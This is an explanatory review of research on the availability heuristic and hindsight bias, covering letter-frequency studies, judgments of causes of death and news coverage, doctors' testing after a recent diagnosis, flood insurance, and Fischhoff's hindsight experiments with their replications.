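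It may be possible to explain how people judge letter frequency without referring to how many words they recall or how easily they recall them. One objection to the 1973 study was that its five consonants were atypical, since most consonants are more common in first position. Sedlmeier and colleagues therefore ran the task in German with 13 letters, including vowels, and asked whether each was more common in the first or second position.

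They first measured availability. For every letter tested, people could think of at least as many words in ten seconds with the letter in first place as in second, and they also found a single word faster when the letter came first. So people should judge every letter to be at least as common in first place as in second, whether they go by how many words they recall or how quickly they recall one. Of a letter's actual appearances in these two positions, the share in first place ranged from 10 percent for C to 99 percent for G.

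Sedlmeier and colleagues then asked 581 students the question in three studies. The students' estimates broadly followed the true order of the letters. In the largest study, in which 390 people judged one letter each, the typical estimate correctly put C, R, N and L more often in second place than in first. A general belief that consonants come first cannot explain this, since it would have put these four in first place too. Having people produce words just before estimating should encourage them to use availability, but it raised the estimates for first place only slightly and did not change the order of the letters.

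The estimates were also too close to 50 percent. Sedlmeier and colleagues had predicted this from a 1953 study of letter frequencies, in which judgments were only about 30 percent as far from the average as the true values were. By that rule, a letter that appears in first place 99 percent of the time should get an estimate of about 65 percent, and one that does so 10 percent of the time should get about 38. People may keep a rough tally of letters as they read and confuse letters that look alike, such as B and P. Two computer models of memory also produced estimates too close to 50 percent when the patterns they stored overlapped.

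If people's estimates are squeezed towards 50 percent, an experimenter who tests only letters that are rare in first place will find that people overestimate how often they appear there. But this does not fully explain the 1973 result, because squeezing can shrink a difference but cannot reverse it, and Tversky and Kahneman's subjects reversed it. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggested that those subjects may have included words of one or two letters, which the instructions told them to leave out.

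German might also differ from English, where spelling and sound match less closely. Peter White made the only earlier attempt to repeat the letter task in English with more letters. He used ten consonants, five more common in first place and five in third. Most people placed eight of the ten correctly but got K and L wrong, as in the 2016 replication.

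## Does availability distort judgments outside the laboratory?

Most people see very few deaths, so what they know about how often murders, strokes and tornadoes kill comes largely from other people and from the news, which covers some deaths far more than others. If availability shapes everyday judgments, people should overestimate how common widely reported causes of death are.

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, tested this with 41 causes of death, including botulism, which killed about 2 Americans a year, and heart disease, which killed about 738,000. In one experiment, 111 students saw pairs of causes and chose the one that killed more people. Strokes killed 85 percent more people than all accidents combined, but only 20 percent of the students chose strokes. In another, 74 people estimated how many people each cause killed a year. As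 a guide, the researchers told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000.

People overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, as they do with letter frequencies. Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted a curve to this tendency and looked at which causes had estimates above or below it. Botulism, tornadoes, floods, homicide, accidents and cancer were among those furthest above. Most of the causes below it, such as asthma, diabetes, stroke and heart disease, seemed to be "undramatic, quiet killers".

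People overestimated homicide only in comparison with other causes of death, though readers have often taken this result to mean that people thought there were more murders than there were. The people who had the motor vehicle figure put homicides at about 8,400 a year, less than half the true 18,900, but the curve predicts only about 4,000 for a cause that common. For diabetes they guessed about 2,100 deaths, while the curve predicts 6,300 and the true number was 39,000.

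Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the news was partly responsible. They counted the deaths reported in the local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, on 184 days in 1975. Homicide was 23 percent rarer than suicide, but the newspaper reported it 9.6 times as often (278 deaths against 29). It reported no deaths from 19 of the causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. The more often the newspaper reported a cause, the further above the curve people's estimates tended to be, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.56 in the two groups.

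The study by Lichtenstein and colleagues became a standard illustration of the availability heuristic. Kahneman wrote in 2011 that "estimates of causes of death are warped by media coverage". But the researchers had identified the dramatic causes by inspecting their results, and never tested whether dramatic and undramatic causes differed reliably.

### Ranking the causes again

The psychologist Thorsten Pachur ran that test more than 40 years later. In *The perception of dramatic risks* (2024), he searched 816 articles for studies that had repeated the work with at least half of the original causes. Two of them had measured both people's judgments and media coverage. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005) questioned 45 people in Germany, and Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012) questioned 85 in Switzerland.

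Pachur ranked the causes of death in each study by actual deaths, by media coverage, and by participants' estimates of deaths. He expressed each rank as the share of the other causes that came lower. In the 1978 data, for example, homicide killed more people than 28 of the other 40 causes, so its true rank was 0.70. Its media rank was about 0.99, because people said they heard about deaths from homicide and car accidents more often than any others. Its judged rank was about 0.83. Homicide therefore ranked 0.29 too high in media coverage and 0.13 too high in people's judgments. Diabetes had a true rank of 0.80, a media rank of 0.25 and a judged rank of about 0.60, so it ranked too low in both.

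The original researchers had not defined "dramatic", so Pachur sorted the causes by what those researchers had written about them. This gave 22 dramatic and 17 undramatic causes and left 2 unsorted. Some of the researchers' remarks described the results of the 1978 study. Botulism, for instance, counts as dramatic only because it was on the list of sensational causes that people had overestimated. The sorting therefore favours the original claim when it is tested on the original data. As an independent measure, Pachur asked 250 Americans to rate how dramatic each cause was, from 1 to 9.

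For each dataset he compared two statistical models of the errors in rank. One used only a cause's true rank, and the other also used how dramatic the cause was. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under the model that includes drama. It works like the multiplier in the engineers and lawyers problem. Someone who thought the two models equally likely before seeing the data should, given a Bayes factor of 8, think the model with drama 8 times as likely as the other. A factor of 1/8 favours the model without drama just as strongly.

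Under the convention Pachur followed, Bayes factors between 1/3 and 3 are inconclusive, those from 3 to 10 are moderate evidence, and those above 30 are very strong evidence. Factors below 1/3 support the opposing hypothesis, and their reciprocals are graded on the same scale. He chose this method because a nonsignificant result on an ordinary test cannot show whether there is no effect or too little data to detect one.

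The table gives the Bayes factors for a difference between dramatic and undramatic causes.

| Data | Media coverage, two categories | Media coverage, drama ratings | People's judgments, two categories | People's judgments, drama ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 747 | 28,120 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 1.9 | 62 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 15,941 | 19,907 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
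| All three | 2,430 | 210,914 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The news exaggerated dramatic causes of death in all three countries, although the German evidence was inconclusive with the two categories. People's judgments exaggerated them only in the 1978 data. The combined results of the three datasets are 5 to 7 times as probable if drama makes no difference to people's judgments than if it does.

In a list of 41 causes, a dramatic cause ranked about 10 places higher in the news than an equally common undramatic one. In people's judgments, it ranked about 1 place higher, with a margin of error from 1 place lower to nearly 4 places higher.

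Pachur's subtitle, "Biased media, but unbiased minds", is slightly stronger than his evidence supports. He also analysed eight datasets that had judgments but no measure of media coverage, and the Bayes factors for all 11 datasets combined were inconclusive (0.40 and 0.67). The estimated shift was about 2 places, and its margin of error excluded zero when he used the drama ratings. People may well rank dramatic causes slightly too high, but only by about a fifth as much as the news does.

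### News and acquaintances

Deaths among people's acquaintances predicted their judgments much better than news coverage did. People in all three studies had also reported deaths among those they knew. Pachur found that, among causes that were equally common in reality, people gave higher estimates for those that had killed more of their acquaintances. The Bayes factor for this link was 120. The Bayes factor for a link between judgments and media coverage was 0.17, which is moderate evidence that there was none, although the 1978 data alone did show one.

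This result undermines the best-known example of the availability heuristic, but not the heuristic itself. Someone who estimates deaths from heart attacks by thinking of acquaintances who had one is still using availability. But people apparently don't give equal weight to every example that comes to mind, as had been assumed. Pachur infers that they discount examples from the news because they doubt that the news is a fair sample. This would be sensible, because deaths among acquaintances matched the true ranking clearly better than media coverage did in the Swiss data, somewhat better in the American data and about equally well in the German data.

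However, these are correlations, so they cannot show whether people distrust the news or just think of their acquaintances first. The analysis also covers only estimates of how many people die. Heavy coverage of murders could still make people more afraid of them, and Pachur notes that the evidence on this is mixed.

His use of ranks also misses any error that leaves the order unchanged. Someone in the 1970s who thought that heart disease killed 370,000 Americans a year, half the true number, would still have ranked it directly above cancer, and the analysis would have shown no error. Pachur answers that ranks were sensitive enough to detect the distortion in the news and in the 1978 judgments.

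He also used averages across people, because the individual answers from 1978 are not available. An average can hide opposite errors if some people overestimate dramatic causes and others underestimate them. The German and Swiss researchers had also analysed individuals and reached similar conclusions.

Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk*, ran an experiment that could show whether thinking of acquaintances changes the estimates. In the experiment, 143 Americans judged 11 causes of death. Before each judgment, they tried to think of either 2 or 8 people they knew who had died that way. They gave higher estimates when asked for 8. These higher estimates may reflect suggestion more than memory, because in 63 percent of cases people could not name anybody, and Efendić intended the request for 8 to hint that the cause was common. If the estimates do reflect memory, they suggest that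 people rely on the number of examples rather than the ease of recalling them, since 8 are harder to recall than 2.

### Doctors after a recent case

People answering a questionnaire have nothing at stake, but doctors have to act on their judgments, and hospital records show what they did. *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department* (Ly, 2021) examined records of 416,720 visits by patients who were short of breath, seen by 7,370 emergency doctors at 104 American hospitals for military veterans. A pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, can cause shortness of breath, and doctors look for it with a blood test or a scan.

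Ly compared how often each doctor tested for embolism before and after diagnosing one. On average, doctors tested 9.0 percent of patients who were short of breath. In the ten days after a diagnosis, the testing rate was 1.4 percentage points higher than in the ten days before, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 2.3 points. This amounts to about one extra test for every 72 patients.

Differences between patients are a poor explanation for the rise in embolism testing, because those who came in after the diagnosis were similar in age, sex, ethnicity and recorded risk to those who came in before it. Doctors did not order more thyroid tests or hand X-rays, so they were not just testing more of everything. They also did not test for embolisms more often after diagnosing a collapsed lung, which is a different condition. Fear of lawsuits is also an unlikely cause, because patients cannot sue these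 doctors in civil court for malpractice. By contrast, in earlier studies that Ly cites, doctors changed their practice after something had gone wrong. For example, they prescribed blood thinners less often after a patient on one had suffered a bleed. Regret or fear of blame could explain that reaction as well as memory could.

The extra tests may or may not have been a mistake. An embolism in one patient does not make one more likely in the next, so a doctor who had been testing the right patients had no reason to change. But a doctor who had been testing too few might have learned something useful from the case. Ly could not tell which kind of doctor was more common. Comparing the share of tests that found an embolism before and after the diagnosis would not settle the question, because the comparison period was designed to end just before a diagnosis and contains no diagnoses. The share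 would therefore be higher afterward, whatever the doctors did.

How long the change lasts can help distinguish learning from the effect of a vivid memory, since a doctor who has learned something should keep testing more, while the effect of a memory should fade. Ly found no significant increase after the first ten days and concluded that the effect did not persist. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because the margins of error for all the later ten-day periods include an increase as large as the first one. Testing was also 0.87 points higher over the 60 days after the diagnosis than over the 60 days before. If it had returned to normal after ten days, the 60-day average would have risen by only about 0.2 points. This calculation is rough because the two comparisons use different baseline periods, but it suggests that much of the increase lasted longer than ten days.

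### Insurance after a flood

Researchers can use flood insurance records to track how people react to a flood for years afterwards. Ordinary home insurance in the United States excludes floods, and owners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy through a federal programme. The price does not depend on whether the home has flooded before. Owners can consult detailed flood maps, and most communities have decades of flood records, so a careful owner should learn little from one more flood.

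*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) compared the number of flood insurance policies per person in flooded and unflooded communities across the United States. After a large flood, that number rose by 8 percent that year and was 9 percent above its earlier level the next year. The increase then shrank, and after nine years it was indistinguishable from zero. The pattern repeated when the same community flooded again.

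A jump in insurance after a flood can be rational, since under Bayes's rule people should also raise their estimate of the risk. Suppose two towns have each flooded 5 times in 50 years, and that residents began with a vague belief equivalent to having seen 1 flood in 10 years. In the standard model that Gallagher tested, they add up the floods and divide by the years, which gives 6/60, or 10 percent a year. If only one town floods the next year, the estimates become 7/61 (11.5 percent) in that town and 6/61 (9.8 percent) in the other. After ten more years without a flood in either town, they fall to 7/71 (9.9 percent) and 6/71 (8.5 percent), so the estimate in the flooded town is still a sixth higher.

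If people used all the past floods in this way, the insurance gap between the towns should close very slowly. When Gallagher simulated this with the real flood history, the model could not match both the size of the jump and the speed of the decline. Models that gave less weight to older floods always fitted better.

Availability predicts this pattern, but it could also arise without anyone forgetting. About 5.5 percent of a typical county's residents move in each year, and newcomers may know nothing about earlier floods. Gallagher found that a model in which everyone remembers perfectly, but counts only the floods since they arrived, could also reproduce the pattern. The increase faded faster in communities with growing populations, as it should if newcomers are responsible, but counties with many new arrivals did not differ reliably from the rest.

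Kousky (2017), in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities*, points out that people who receive federal disaster aid must maintain flood insurance, so this requirement may also explain some of the new purchases.

This rule cannot easily explain why the number of policies also rose in places that stayed dry. Gallagher found an increase of about 3 percent in unflooded communities that shared a television market with a flooded one. Local stations there broadcast more than three times as many stories about floods as stations elsewhere. The increase was the same in communities far from the flood as in those close to it. It was no larger when the flood had hit the county whose flood history was most like the viewers' own, although viewers should have learned the most about their own risk from that flood. This is the study's best evidence that people respond to a reminder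 regardless of what they can learn from it. It also suggests that the news can affect what people do about a risk, even if it has little effect on how they rank causes of death.

A storm can also give people new information about their risk. Ortega (2024), in *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery*, used building-level records of flooding in New York during Hurricane Sandy and found that the risk remained fairly high up to 250 metres outside the official flood zone. In the published version of the study, *Learning from experience*, Petkov and Ortega (2025) report that the storm led to large increases in insurance both inside and outside the zone. The increase disappeared after three years inside the zone but was highly persistent outside it. One plausible reason is that buyers inside the zone receive documents about the flood risk when they buy a home, while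 people just outside may have thought they were safe until the storm. If so, the people outside kept their insurance because they had learned that they were at risk.

Even a temporary reaction to a flood may bring people closer to the right decision. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two thirds of American properties exposed to flooding have no flood insurance. Gallagher says the prevailing view among researchers is that too few people buy it, and argues that anyone who discounts old floods will probably underestimate the risk. On that view, the serious error is letting a policy lapse in the years when no flood comes to mind. Gallagher is cautious because most owners pay premiums 30 to 40 percent higher than their expected damage, and some people who buy insurance after seeing a distant flood on television may not need it.

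## What is hindsight bias, and how well established is it?

A flood can change what people think about the past as well as what they expect in the future. After a river bursts its banks, the earlier warning signs look plain, and residents may feel the town should have seen the flood coming. They might be right, but they know how the event turned out, and the officials who had to interpret the warnings did not. Psychologists call a judgment made without this outcome knowledge a foresight judgment, and one made with it a hindsight judgment.

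Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. More than 800 scholarly papers had discussed it by the time Roese and Vohs published their review *Hindsight Bias* (2012). The two main methods for studying it come from experiments that Fischhoff ran in Israel in the early 1970s, one set alone and the other with Ruth Beyth.

### A war in Nepal

Fischhoff ran the solo experiments as a doctoral student at the Hebrew University. His paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, appeared in 1975, and a journal on safety in health care reprinted it in 2003. Historians had complained that events seem inevitable once people know they happened. Fischhoff called this tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable "creeping determinism", to distinguish it from philosophical determinism, the conscious belief that whatever happens has to happen.

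In Experiment 1, students read about 150 words on an event whose outcome they were unlikely to know. One passage described the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814, and gave reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave fighters on ground that suited them, and the older British commanders were used to war on the plains. The students then assigned probabilities totaling 100 percent to four possible outcomes.

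One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with a final sentence added, saying that one of the four outcomes had actually happened. The British did win, so three of these groups read a false report. This let Fischhoff check whether a report makes an outcome seem more likely even when it is untrue.

The table gives the average answers of 100 English-speaking students, with 20 in each group.

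| Outcome | Probability with no report | Probability when the passage reported this outcome | Increase in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 2.6 times |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 2.3 times |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 1.9 times |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 2.6 times |

Students who read no report of the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 percent, or odds of about 0.51 to 1. Students who read that the British had won put it at 57.2 percent, or odds of about 1.34 to 1, which is about 2.6 times as high. Odds allow a fair comparison between likely and unlikely outcomes. The peace settlement gained only 14.7 percentage points and the British victory gained 23.4, but the odds rose by about the same factor in both cases.

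Fischhoff also used three other passages, one about a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two about patients in psychotherapy. He gave each of the Gurkha and Atlanta passages to two groups of students. This produced 24 comparisons of an outcome's judged probability with and without a report that it had happened. The probability was higher with the report in all 24, by between 3.6 and 23.4 points and by 10.8 on average. The odds roughly doubled, and reports of unlikely outcomes tended to multiply them by more.

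Writers most naturally pick the British victory as their example, and it had the largest shift of all. To save space, Fischhoff printed figures for only 16 of the 24 comparisons, and those 16 average 13.5 points. The other eight must have averaged about 5. They came from two groups, one that read about the Gurkhas in Hebrew and one that read about Atlanta without having studied statistics. Reporting an outcome still raised its estimated probability every time in these groups, but by much less than in the published comparisons.

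Reading about the outcome also changed which facts students considered relevant. They rated the relevance of each sentence in the passage to the outcome from 1 to 7. One sentence said that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Hebrew-speaking students who read of a British victory rated it 5.8 on average, compared with 4.1 for those who read of a Gurkha victory and 4.3 for those who were not told the outcome.

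### Answering as if one did not know

Experiment 1 does not show that anyone made a mistake. Nobody knows the correct probability of each outcome of a war that happened only once, and Fischhoff accepted that learning who won might be a good reason to revise one's opinion of the two armies. To show an error, he needed a question whose answers could be checked against a standard, so he asked people what they would have thought if they had not been told the outcome.

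In Experiment 2, 80 students read the passages with a reported outcome and had to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. Their answers were compared with those of people who had not seen a report, so a student who had learned something from the outcome could still answer correctly by ignoring it. But the students gave reported outcomes an average of 9.2 points more than people without a report did, nearly as large a difference as the 10.8 points in Experiment 1. Either they did not notice that the report had influenced them, or they noticed and could not undo its influence.

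In Experiment 3, 94 students guessed how students at other universities had judged the events. Some had read a reported outcome and knew that those other students had not. Their guesses for that outcome were 8.7 points higher than those of classmates who had read no report. People who assess somebody else's decision, such as historians, jurors and managers, face the same task. If they attribute their own later knowledge to the person who made the decision, an unlucky choice will look careless.

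The evidence that outcome knowledge leads people into error therefore comes mainly from Experiments 2 and 3, and each has a weakness. Fischhoff compared the students in Experiment 2 with those who had read no report in Experiment 1, some of whom came from another university, so differences between the classes might have affected the result. Experiment 3 avoids this problem because both groups came from the same class, but like the other two experiments, it had only about 20 people in each group.

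Small groups produce erratic results, as the Gurkha passage shows. In Experiment 2, students who read that the British had won and tried to ignore it put the probability of a British victory at 29.8 percent, against 29.4 percent for students who had read no report of the outcome. The average shift across the four outcomes was about 1 point, compared with 8 to 14 points for the other three passages. Fischhoff could see no reason for this except chance, and Experiment 3 supports him, since the same passage produced a shift of about 9 points there. Still, the war in Nepal is an imperfect standard demonstration of hindsight bias, because it produced almost no shift in one of the two experiments that matter most.

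### Remembering a prediction

*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974), which became a journal article the following year, reports a separate study of whether people can remember their own predictions. Before President Richard Nixon visited China in February 1972 and the Soviet Union in May, Israeli students gave the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes for each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once, or the Americans and Soviets agreeing to a joint space programme. Between two weeks and several months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked the same students to reproduce their original probabilities. Students who had forgotten were to give the figure they would have given before the trip. Finally, the students marked which events they believed had taken place.

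For each student, the researchers counted how many remembered probabilities had moved towards what the student believed had happened and how many had moved away. About two thirds of the 116 students had more that moved towards it. For events they believed had happened, 74 percent remembered mostly higher probabilities than they had given. For events they believed had not happened, only 57 percent remembered mostly lower ones, which could easily be due to chance.

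The difference between students' original and recalled estimates could be large. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted separate lines to the typical answers for events people thought had happened and events they thought had not. On these lines, a student who had originally said 50 percent would later recall having said a little over 70 percent if they thought the event had happened and a little under 40 percent if they thought it had not. Longer delays apparently made the bias more common. For events that students believed had happened, 84 percent of students showed the bias after three to six months, compared with 67 percent after two weeks, though a difference of this size falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

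These errors matter for learning because they make people's predictions seem more accurate than they were. The students' original probabilities were fairly accurate overall, but they were too sure that unlikely things would not happen. As far as they knew, 10 percent of the events they had given no chance occurred, as did 16 percent of those they had given a 5 percent chance. Hardly any of the events they remembered rating below 30 percent had occurred. Tversky and Kahneman had suggested that people do not notice their poor calibration because they never tally their past predictions. The Nixon study suggests that people who tallied them from memory would miss most of the surprises.

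Only 53 percent of the students who made predictions in the study were in class for the second questionnaire, and the researchers reached some of the rest by post. The instructions also let people reconstruct answers they had forgotten, so the results do not show how much of the error comes from memory itself. Another 64 students, who had made no predictions, estimated what they would have said beforehand. Their answers leaned towards the outcomes about as often as those of the students who had made predictions, which suggests that reconstruction plays a large part.

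### Two designs

Researchers still use two designs, both found in early studies of the bias. In a memory design, such as the Nixon study, people make a prediction, learn the outcome, and then try to recall their prediction. In a hypothetical design, such as Fischhoff's questions about an unfamiliar war, people who know the outcome answer as if they did not, and the researcher compares their answers with those of people who never learned it.

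In a memory design, researchers can compare the answers people recall with the original answers on file. But people also forget, so someone who said 90 percent and later recalls 75 may simply have settled on a less extreme number. Researchers can account for this by revealing the answers to only half the questions, as Giroux, Derksen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19*. Suppose people guess the lengths of several rivers, and their average guess for a river that is really 900 kilometres long is 500. Those who have since learned the true length recall an average guess of 600, while those who haven't learned it recall 520. Ordinary forgetting accounts for 20 kilometres of the shift, and knowing the answer accounts for the other 80.

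A hypothetical design doesn't require a second session or rely on participants remembering earlier answers, so it suits events that are already over. But because it compares different people, it can show that a group is biased, not that any particular member is. It also requires people to imagine not knowing something they know, and they may interpret that instruction differently. For example, a student might reason that an intelligent reader would have expected the British victory, and answer as that reader would.

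### Three kinds of judgment

Many researchers now distinguish three parts of hindsight bias, although researchers once assumed that both designs measured the same thing. Roese and Vohs sum up each part in a phrase. Distorted memory ("I said it would happen") is misremembering one's own earlier judgment. Inevitability ("It had to happen") is a belief about the world, that the event was bound to occur. Foreseeability ("I knew it would happen") is a belief about oneself, that one could have seen the event coming. Someone who had given a meeting between Nixon and Mao a 40 percent chance might later recall saying 70 percent, think that the diplomacy could only have led to a meeting, or feel that they had known it would happen. None of these strictly implies another. For example, a pandemic may seem inevitable in a world of constant air travel to a person who had no idea that one was coming.

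Researchers have not settled how the three are related. Roese and Vohs arrange them as levels, with memory at the bottom and foreseeability at the top, and propose that beliefs at a higher level influence the levels below, though they concede that the evidence for this is sparse. Giroux and colleagues cite 2008 work led by the psychologist Hartmut Blank, in which the three were largely uncorrelated and could move in opposite directions.

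Giroux and colleagues measured all three during the COVID-19 pandemic. From June 2020, people in Canada and the United States forecast the numbers of cases and deaths in six countries. They also rated how foreseeable and how inevitable the pandemic had been. Eight to ten weeks later, they learned the current numbers and tried to recall their forecasts (a memory design, with data from 175 people). In a hypothetical design with 754 people, new participants who had seen the numbers estimated what an uninformed person would have forecast two months before. There was hindsight bias in both the recalled and the estimated forecasts. But people rated the pandemic as unforeseeable and avoidable, and these ratings generally did not change between the two dates.

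This is good evidence that people can misremember their forecasts without coming to believe that the event had to happen. It is weaker evidence on whether the other two parts of hindsight bias exist for COVID-19. As Giroux and colleagues point out, the pandemic was already under way when people first rated it, so nobody rated it in foresight. Any increase in how inevitable it seemed might have come in March 2020, before the study began. The forecasts and the ratings also concerned different things. A person could be wrong about how many Italians would fall ill by October and still have a settled view on whether the outbreak could have been stopped.

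### How large is the effect?

Two meta-analyses give similar estimates of the size of hindsight bias. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and giving it a higher probability. With groups of equal size, this corresponds to an effect size, d, of about 0.35. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 effects from 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39, with a margin of error from 0.36 to 0.42.

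In Fischhoff's Experiment 1, slightly over 70 percent of the students who were told an outcome gave it a higher probability than the average student who was not told. If the answers followed a bell curve, that would be an effect size (d) of a little over 0.5, somewhat larger than the average effect later researchers have found.

The close agreement between the two meta-analyses is weaker support than it looks, because Guilbault and colleagues were updating the same literature and probably included many of the same older experiments. Of their 95 studies, 83 had been published, so publication bias may also have inflated the average, as it apparently did in research on ease of retrieval. The narrow margin of error applies only to the average, and individual studies can still vary widely around it.

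Some of that variation is systematic. Both teams found larger effects with almanac questions, which ask for facts such as the distance between two cities. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects with real events and case histories, so the overall average probably overstates the bias in the situations people care about most. Effects were also larger when the outcome was neutral than when it was good or bad. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that the size of the effect depended on how familiar people were with the task and the kind of outcome information they received.

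Christensen-Szalanski and Willham called the effect small and thought it might be less worrying than researchers commonly assumed. Its correlation of 0.17 means that knowing the outcome accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in people's answers. They also estimated how many people would make a different decision because of the bias. Depending on the conditions, the minimum was 0 percent of the population and the maximum was between 7 and 27 percent. The range is wide because a shift in probability changes a decision only if it moves someone past the point at which they would act. A juror who goes from 20 to 30 percent sure that an accident was foreseeable will probably still find for the defendant, but one who goes from 45 to 55 percent may not.

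Wu, Shimojo and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, cite an effect of the same size, 0.39, and call it large. Their own experiment shows that the bias extends beyond verbal puzzles. They asked 97 people to judge whether very blurred photographs, which gradually became clearer but never fully sharp, contained a human being. Other people then estimated what share of the 97 had said yes. One group of 20 estimators saw each sharp photograph first, and so knew the answer.

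Among photographs that the judges had found equally hard to read, the group that saw the sharp versions gave estimates about 35 percentage points higher when the picture included a person. The gap was 18 points in a group that learned the answer in words and 8 points in a group that received no answer. All of them could earn up to 10 dollars for accuracy, so carelessness is a poor explanation. For the people who saw the sharp versions, the average d over 80 photographs was 0.52. When Wu and colleagues grouped their data in the same way as the data on Nixon's trips, the two sets matched closely, although the photograph data concern eyesight and other people's answers, while the Nixon data concern politics and people's own answers.

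### Do the founding experiments replicate?

Hindsight bias is a famous finding, but the original experiments have surprisingly few direct replications. FORRT's online atlas, which also covers replications of the availability studies, lists one success and two failures for Fischhoff (1975), *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*.

In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) successfully repeated Fischhoff's Experiment 2, in which people who know the outcome are asked to answer as if they did not. They tested 890 people, more than ten times Fischhoff's number, and found an average d of 0.60, larger than the average in either meta-analysis.

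Chen and colleagues also repeated an experiment from *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977). In the original, people read the designs of some studies. One group then read the results, and the other considered the same results as possibilities. Those who knew the results found them less surprising and thought they were more likely to recur if someone repeated the study. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in 608 people, with an average effect size of d = 0.40. This is a different kind of hindsight bias because it concerns predictions about the future. People who have just read a result may trust it too much for the same reason they think they would have guessed it.

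In *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) found little hindsight bias in a related task. They gave 112 online workers and then 166 psychology students descriptions of four studies, such as one on television and children's language. Knowing that a result was real did not consistently make either group think it was more likely to recur. Online workers who did not know the results tended to find them more surprising than those who did, but the difference was reliable for only one of the four studies.

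The procedure probably shrank the effect. Every participant had to explain how the study could have come out differently before giving any rating, and Munnich and colleagues suspect that this reduced the bias. The participants who had not seen the real result also had to explain why it might occur, which could have made it seem more likely to them as well. The samples were also small, with about 37 workers or 55 students in each of the three conditions. If the true d was 0.4, a comparison between two groups would detect it only about 40 percent of the time with the workers and 55 percent with the students. The experiments are therefore weak evidence against the result of Chen and colleagues.

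The failures to repeat Fischhoff's Experiment 2 are harder to dismiss. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) repeated it with 431 Brazilians, and they registered their plan in advance so that they could not adjust the analysis to suit the results. People who knew an outcome and tried to ignore it did not differ significantly from people who had never learned it. The pooled effect across all comparisons was d = 0.12. The reported margin of error, from 0.07 to 0.37, must contain a misprint, because the estimate should lie near the middle. A minus sign may be missing before 0.07, in which case the margin would include zero. Either way, the upper limit is well below the 0.60 reported by Chen and colleagues.

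The other failure in the atlas, by Pinto in 2024, looks like another report of the Brazilian project by Seda and colleagues. Both extended Fischhoff's experiment to symptoms of depression, and the sentence the atlas quotes from Pinto's results is almost word for word the same as one in Seda and colleagues' summary. If so, the record for Experiment 2 is one large success and one large failure.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.60 and 0.12 in samples of this size. If Seda and colleagues split their participants evenly among the original design's five groups, each group had about 86 people, enough to detect a d of 0.6 almost every time. The dullness of an old colonial war can't be the reason either, because Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects with neutral outcomes. Nationality alone is also a doubtful explanation. Wu and colleagues cite a 2002 comparison across four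 continents in which researchers found the bias everywhere except among Germans and Dutch people, who may have been more familiar with the questions.

A more plausible explanation is that the effect depends heavily on the passage and on how people interpret the instructions. Fischhoff's Experiment 2 found shifts of 8 to 14 points for three passages but only about 1 point for the Gurkha passage, so a team that relied on that passage could find almost no effect without contradicting the original. The outcome also appears in a single sentence at the end of the text, and participants who skim past it have no outcome knowledge to ignore. Translation could make that sentence stronger or weaker. These are guesses, but researchers could test them by giving the same passages to people in several countries and then checking whether they remembered the reported outcome.

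The Brazilian result is a good reason to distrust any claim about how large the bias will be for a particular story, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the bias exists. Researchers have also found it without using Fischhoff's passages, in experiments with remembered forecasts, almanac questions, blurred photographs and pandemic case numbers. Some of those experiments compare people with their own recorded answers.

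It is less clear whether hindsight bias appears as widely as psychologists have assumed. In his retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff maintains that researchers have found it in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings, but some specialists have become more cautious. Many scientists recommend preregistration, which means publicly recording a study's predictions and methods in advance, partly because they expect researchers to feel afterwards that they had predicted whatever they found. In *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) asked 351 people presenting posters at conferences how expected their results seemed to them. The answers had no relation to whether the presenters had preregistered the study (correlation −0.01).

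Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* quotes the team's conclusion that "the generality of the hindsight bias phenomenon has been overestimated". Their survey alone cannot establish this. Researchers who preregister may differ from those who do not, and a result can seem expected because the prediction was good. The correlation would also be near zero if both groups were equally biased and preregistration had not reduced the bias. To distinguish these possibilities, the team would have needed a record of what each presenter expected before seeing the data.

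## Why does knowing the outcome change what people think they knew?

Even if hindsight bias is less general than psychologists once assumed, it still needs an explanation. Fischhoff considered several explanations in 1975, and later theorists have mostly refined them.

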